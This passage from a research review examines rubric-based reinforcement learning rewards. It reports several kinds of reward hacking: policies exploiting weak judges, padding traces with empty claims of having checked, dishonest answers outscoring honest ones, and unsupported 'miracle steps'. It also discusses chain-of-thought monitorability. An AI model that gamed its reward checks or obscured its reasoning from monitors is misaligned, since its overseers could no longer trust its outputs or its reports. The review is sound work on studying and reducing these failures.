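Digit-cancelling is a partial exception, because it usually leads to wrong answers on other problems. A criterion against it could therefore pass a test based on answers to many problems, and a judge could then apply it to the sweets problem. But the test would not show whether the judge's verdicts are right when digit-cancelling happens to give the correct answer, because the answer is correct whether or not the verdict is.

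Such faults are common in long traces. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) turned 1,260 traces into graphs that show how each step depends on earlier ones, and had a language model judge whether the reasoning steps were correct. In the traces of reasoning models, most of the wrong steps were not used to derive the final answer. Some of these faults may not matter, such as a slip that the model notices and corrects, but others would matter to anyone who relied on the reasoning, such as a false claim about a medicine in a trace that still recommends the right dose.

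Whether it is an error for a reward to accept a right answer that came from flawed steps depends on the reward's purpose. Gupta and Joshi point out that it is an error if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning.

Testing criteria for these faults requires labels that do not depend on the answer. The permutation test stays the same, except that the labels "sound" and "flawed" replace "right answer" and "wrong answer", and every trace in the test has a right answer. Even a small set can be informative. Suppose people label ten traces flawed and ten sound, and a criterion fails six of the flawed ones and one of the sound ones. The p-value is 0.03, which would be reasonable evidence if only one criterion was tested, but not if this was the best of ten.

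Some suitable labels already exist, including those in ProcessBench for solutions that contain wrong steps but reach the right answer. *Hard2Verify* (2025) has human verdicts on 1,860 steps from 200 solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems, and 780 of those steps are wrong. Its labels could be used to check whether the steps people marked wrong also fail a criterion. Human labels contain mistakes too, but those mistakes don't depend on whether the final answer is right.

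Model-written labels are cheaper but riskier. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) prompts a model with the rest of the trace and tells it to mark a step wrong if later reasoning had to correct it, even when the final answer is right. This should catch many of the mistakes that models later correct. It gives no extra help with digit-cancelling, because the model never corrects that mistake in the trace.

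In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, an expert reviewed the steps that a judge had flagged in solutions with correct answers. Only 7 of the 15 flags were correct. The judge and an automatic arithmetic check together found 36% of the flawed steps in those solutions. The expert study is small, but if labels like these replaced human ones, a criterion that caught the flawed steps they missed would appear to raise false alarms.

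## What models learn when trained on generated criteria

A criterion can predict right answers on new traces and then stop predicting them once training rewards it. Suppose a model solves 100 problems and checks the result in 40 of its traces. Of those 40, 32 reach the right answer, compared with 30 of the other 60. The correlation between checking and getting the right answer is 0.30, so "checks the result" would pass RLCER's threshold of 0.2. Before training, the model mostly writes about checking when it has actually checked.

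Suppose training rewards this criterion on the sweets problem. A trace can satisfy it by comparing the two jars: 5 × 64 and 16 × 20 are both 320, so the shares match. It can also end with "I have checked this result and it is correct", which a lenient judge will accept. In a group of eight rollouts with right answers, one might do the calculation, three might write the empty sentence and four might do neither. The four that pass each get an advantage of +1, so three of the four rewarded traces reinforce the empty sentence. Once every trace ends with that sentence, the criterion is saturated.

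A stricter judge would require the calculation to be shown, but the digit-cancelling trace can include that too. Its answer is right, so the check succeeds. The judge has applied the criterion correctly, but the reasoning is no better because the invalid step is still there.

Training can go wrong because the judge credits a reasoning trace with meeting a criterion it doesn't meet, or because the trace meets the criterion but isn't any better. Gupta and Joshi distinguish these failures in their review because a better judge fixes only the first.

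### Credits that stronger judges reject

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both failures on whole answers in medicine and science, not reasoning steps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on model-written rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. The strong judge's verdicts matched the majority of three frontier models 92% of the time, while the weak judge's matched 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science.

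Every 25 training iterations, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three frontier models rejected it. If w_k is the weight of criterion k, N_k is 1 for a new credit and J_k is 1 when all three models reject it, then

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

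The weak judge's 65% error rate covers only newly credited criteria, not all criteria. The rate can also rise because the policy has fewer real improvements left to make. But with the weak judge, the policy's score on HealthBench, an outside test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still rising at the end of training.

GPT-5.4 sorted the 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36.0%, the judge had accepted part of a compound requirement, such as a simplified fraction when the criterion also required the rule. In 34.6%, it had inferred something not stated in the answer, and in 29.4% it had accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the precise claim required. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria might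 therefore help even with a strong judge.

A judge's weakness does no harm until the policy finds it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that gives judges known biases to study this. Gupta and Joshi report that policies learned to exploit six of eight such biases, after between 68 and 478 training steps, and never found the other two. Policies took longer when the bias was less related to the task.

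### Answers that meet the rubric and get worse

The strong judge did not make up for a badly specified rubric. In the medical run, the three frontier models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Judges tend to favour long responses, which should have helped the trained policy.

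Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were weighted too heavily towards rewarding content. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and the policy's success on them rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Success on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content, which carried 8.6% of the weight, fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing the facts that an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. This explanation rests on correlations and on one training run per setting. It would also apply to reasoning traces, since SRaR's rubrics list far more key steps than pitfalls.

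HealthBench has the same imbalance, with 76.1% of its weight on content that should be present. HealthBench scores can therefore rise despite this failure, which is a reason for caution about other methods that report gains on the benchmark.

Some criteria are false. For *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built 169 tasks whose evidence cannot support the requested answer. One task is to give the probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the supplied documents report no prevention trials. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric with a criterion that gave full marks for 0.0%, as if a lack of trials proved that the drug has no effect. An answer that followed this reasoning scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that explained why the documents gave no such probability scored 36.

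An attacking model found a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as the honest one on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which of eleven models wrote the rubrics. These rates depend heavily on the final check for dishonesty. For one set of rubrics and answers on 45 of the harder tasks, changing only that check raised the rate from 33.3% to 75.6%. The attacker could read the rubric, which a policy in training normally cannot, so the experiment shows that the rubrics can be exploited but not how often a policy would learn to exploit them during training.

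### Rubric Dropout

With a fixed rubric, a policy that finds a cheap way to satisfy a criterion earns the reward for it at every training step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, make this less dependable by leaving a random part of the rubric out of the reward each time. If m_k is 1 for a criterion that counts at this step and 0 for a hidden one, and c_k is the judge's verdict, the reward is

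$$\tilde r = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

All rollouts for a prompt share the same hidden criteria. Otherwise, one rollout could beat another just because it was scored on easier criteria. The judge still assesses the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra compute for judging.

Let d_k be the number of points by which criterion k lifts a rollout above its group's average. If each criterion drops out with probability f, then before the division by the standard deviation

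$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k d_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2$$

Suppose two rollouts are both 4 points above average, the first through a single criterion and the second through 1 point on each of four. If half the criteria drop out, both are 2 points above average in the long run. But the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second, so the training signal is noisier for a rollout that depends on one criterion. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this only as an intuition.

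Dropping criteria at random is less effective when some are near-copies of each other. If three criteria reward the same thing and each is dropped independently half the time, all three are absent only one time in eight, and otherwise at least one still gives the reward. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, which removes the shared reward half the time.

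Some of these groups contain criteria that don't overlap. One rubric is for a problem that asks for the probability of rolling a number that is neither odd nor a multiple of 5. The method groups "identifies the multiples of 5" with "identifies the odd numbers", although a solution could get one right and the other wrong. This matters less than it would if the method deleted near-copies, because the criteria it hides return at later steps.

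Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. They again judged whole answers, using GPT-4o-mini during training. Every 20 training steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, also graded the model's answers to questions from other benchmarks. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%.

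The table gives averages for the 8-billion-parameter model over steps 400 to 600. Wrong credits are criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted but the stronger judge rejected, shown as a share of all criteria.

| Criteria hidden | Medicine, stronger judge's score | Medicine, wrong credits | Science, stronger judge's score | Science, wrong credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
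| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Block Dropout added another 0.8 to 2.8 points to the stronger judge's score, depending on the subject and model size. Hiding 60% of the criteria lowered the medical score to 27.7%, probably because too little of the rubric remained.

The science gains for the largest model are convincing, but the medical gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Nearly every setting had only one run. The exception was the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine, where two runs with dropout (half the criteria hidden) scored 26.2% and 23.1%. The run without dropout scored 23.2%, so the second dropout run showed no gain.

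Dropout also slows the decline without preventing it. In science, the largest model's best score without dropout was 67.5%, compared with an average of 57.4% late in training with half the criteria hidden. Stopping training at the best score would have helped more than dropout, but finding that point this way requires regular grading by an expensive judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the method measures how much less probable those answers are under the same policy without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric rewards without seeing it. In their four main runs, this measure tracked the frontier models' rubric scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of them. Because those scores used the training rubric, the signal can help detect when the policy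 is fooling the judge, but not when the rubric rewards the wrong things.

Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried the opposite, giving more weight to criteria on which the rollouts differ. This approach scored 27.0% on the medical task, lower than training with no intervention, and had the most wrong credits. They tested a simplified version in a single run, but the result points to a risk for methods such as AudioRubrics that select criteria for variation, because a criterion may vary when the model has just begun to game it in some rollouts.

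### Miracle steps

The closest evidence for reasoning traces comes from Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They studied correct answers that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on outcomes, had reached by unsound reasoning. Human annotators helped sort the faults into six kinds. One is numerical coincidence, which the paper illustrates with cancelling the sixes in 16/64. Another is the **miracle step**, in which the correct result appears without derivation after confused or failed attempts.

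To discourage such faults, Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem, with instructions to accept any valid solution method. A small reward model learned from Gemini's scores to rate a whole trace from 0 to 10, without crediting individual steps. This rating then replaced the outcome reward.

The main measure, Verified Pass@N, is the chance that at least one of N attempts reaches the right answer by reasoning that Gemini accepts as sound. On AIME 2024 with 1,024 attempts, it was 26.7% after outcome training and 62.6% after rubric training. Ordinary Pass@N, which counts any right answer, was 57.9% and 83.9% respectively. About 26 points of the 36-point difference in Verified Pass@N therefore match the difference in ordinary Pass@N, and the other 10 come from a smaller gap between the two measures after rubric training.

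The mix of faults among right answers changed too:

| Fault | After outcome training | After rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an operation without checking that it is allowed | 232 | 113 |
| Relies on an unproven assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Contains an error that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores for the reward model and judged the results, so the policy may partly have learned to produce whatever Gemini scores highly. The team checked Gemini's verdicts against those of human annotators and found that they matched well (an F1 score of 0.90) and did not favour the rubric-trained model. Much of the improvement is therefore probably real, although the study never compared the rubrics with direct scoring of traces by Gemini. The small reward model was less reliable, and 17.6% of the traces it gave full marks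 were unsound.

Mang and colleagues attribute the rise in harmless errors to longer, more detailed reasoning, which leaves more room for slips. They rule out padding because longer traces were less likely to have both a right answer and sound reasoning (a correlation of −0.24). But hard problems lead to both longer traces and more mistakes, so this correlation doesn't show whether the reward model favours length.

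The consistency test that Jia and colleagues used for AutoRubric is weaker, because faulty reasoning passes if the answer follows from it. It did show that the share of rollouts that contradicted themselves kept growing during outcome training and stayed lower with derived criteria. Models can also achieve consistency without such criteria. Perception-R1, another published model, lost only 1.2 points when self-contradicting answers didn't count, compared with 2.0 for AutoRubric, although its accuracy was lower.

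Rewording a trace is a more direct way to tell better reasoning from better presentation, because sound reasoning should score the same after rewording. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a policy was trained against a process reward model and lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its responses. Rephrasing can introduce errors, so presentation may account for less than 43% of the gain.

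### The dispute over rewarding visible reasoning

A trace can be sound without showing how the model got its answer. When Mang and colleagues had their model answer without writing out any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely replies for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other faults. The model may have remembered some of these answers. Rewarding complete derivations could teach the model to write a valid argument for an answer it already had.

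Rewarding visible reasoning may therefore make it weaker evidence of how a model reached its answer, because the text then also serves to earn the reward. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) write in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the chance to monitor reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour may be fragile, and they recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI reports in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its written reasoning, and it expects more capable models to be harder to monitor this way. That finding concerns reinforcement learning in general, not rewards for reasoning in particular.

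One reason to supervise reasoning is that leaving it alone does not keep it honest. Outcome training rewards a miracle step as much as a proof when both reach the right answer, and it made Jia and colleagues' model contradict itself more often. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's output. They tested this on three models whose reasoning earlier training had made harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. Their reward uses neither a judge nor written criteria, so the model has no verdict to game. A rubric reward uses both, so it may not have the same effect.
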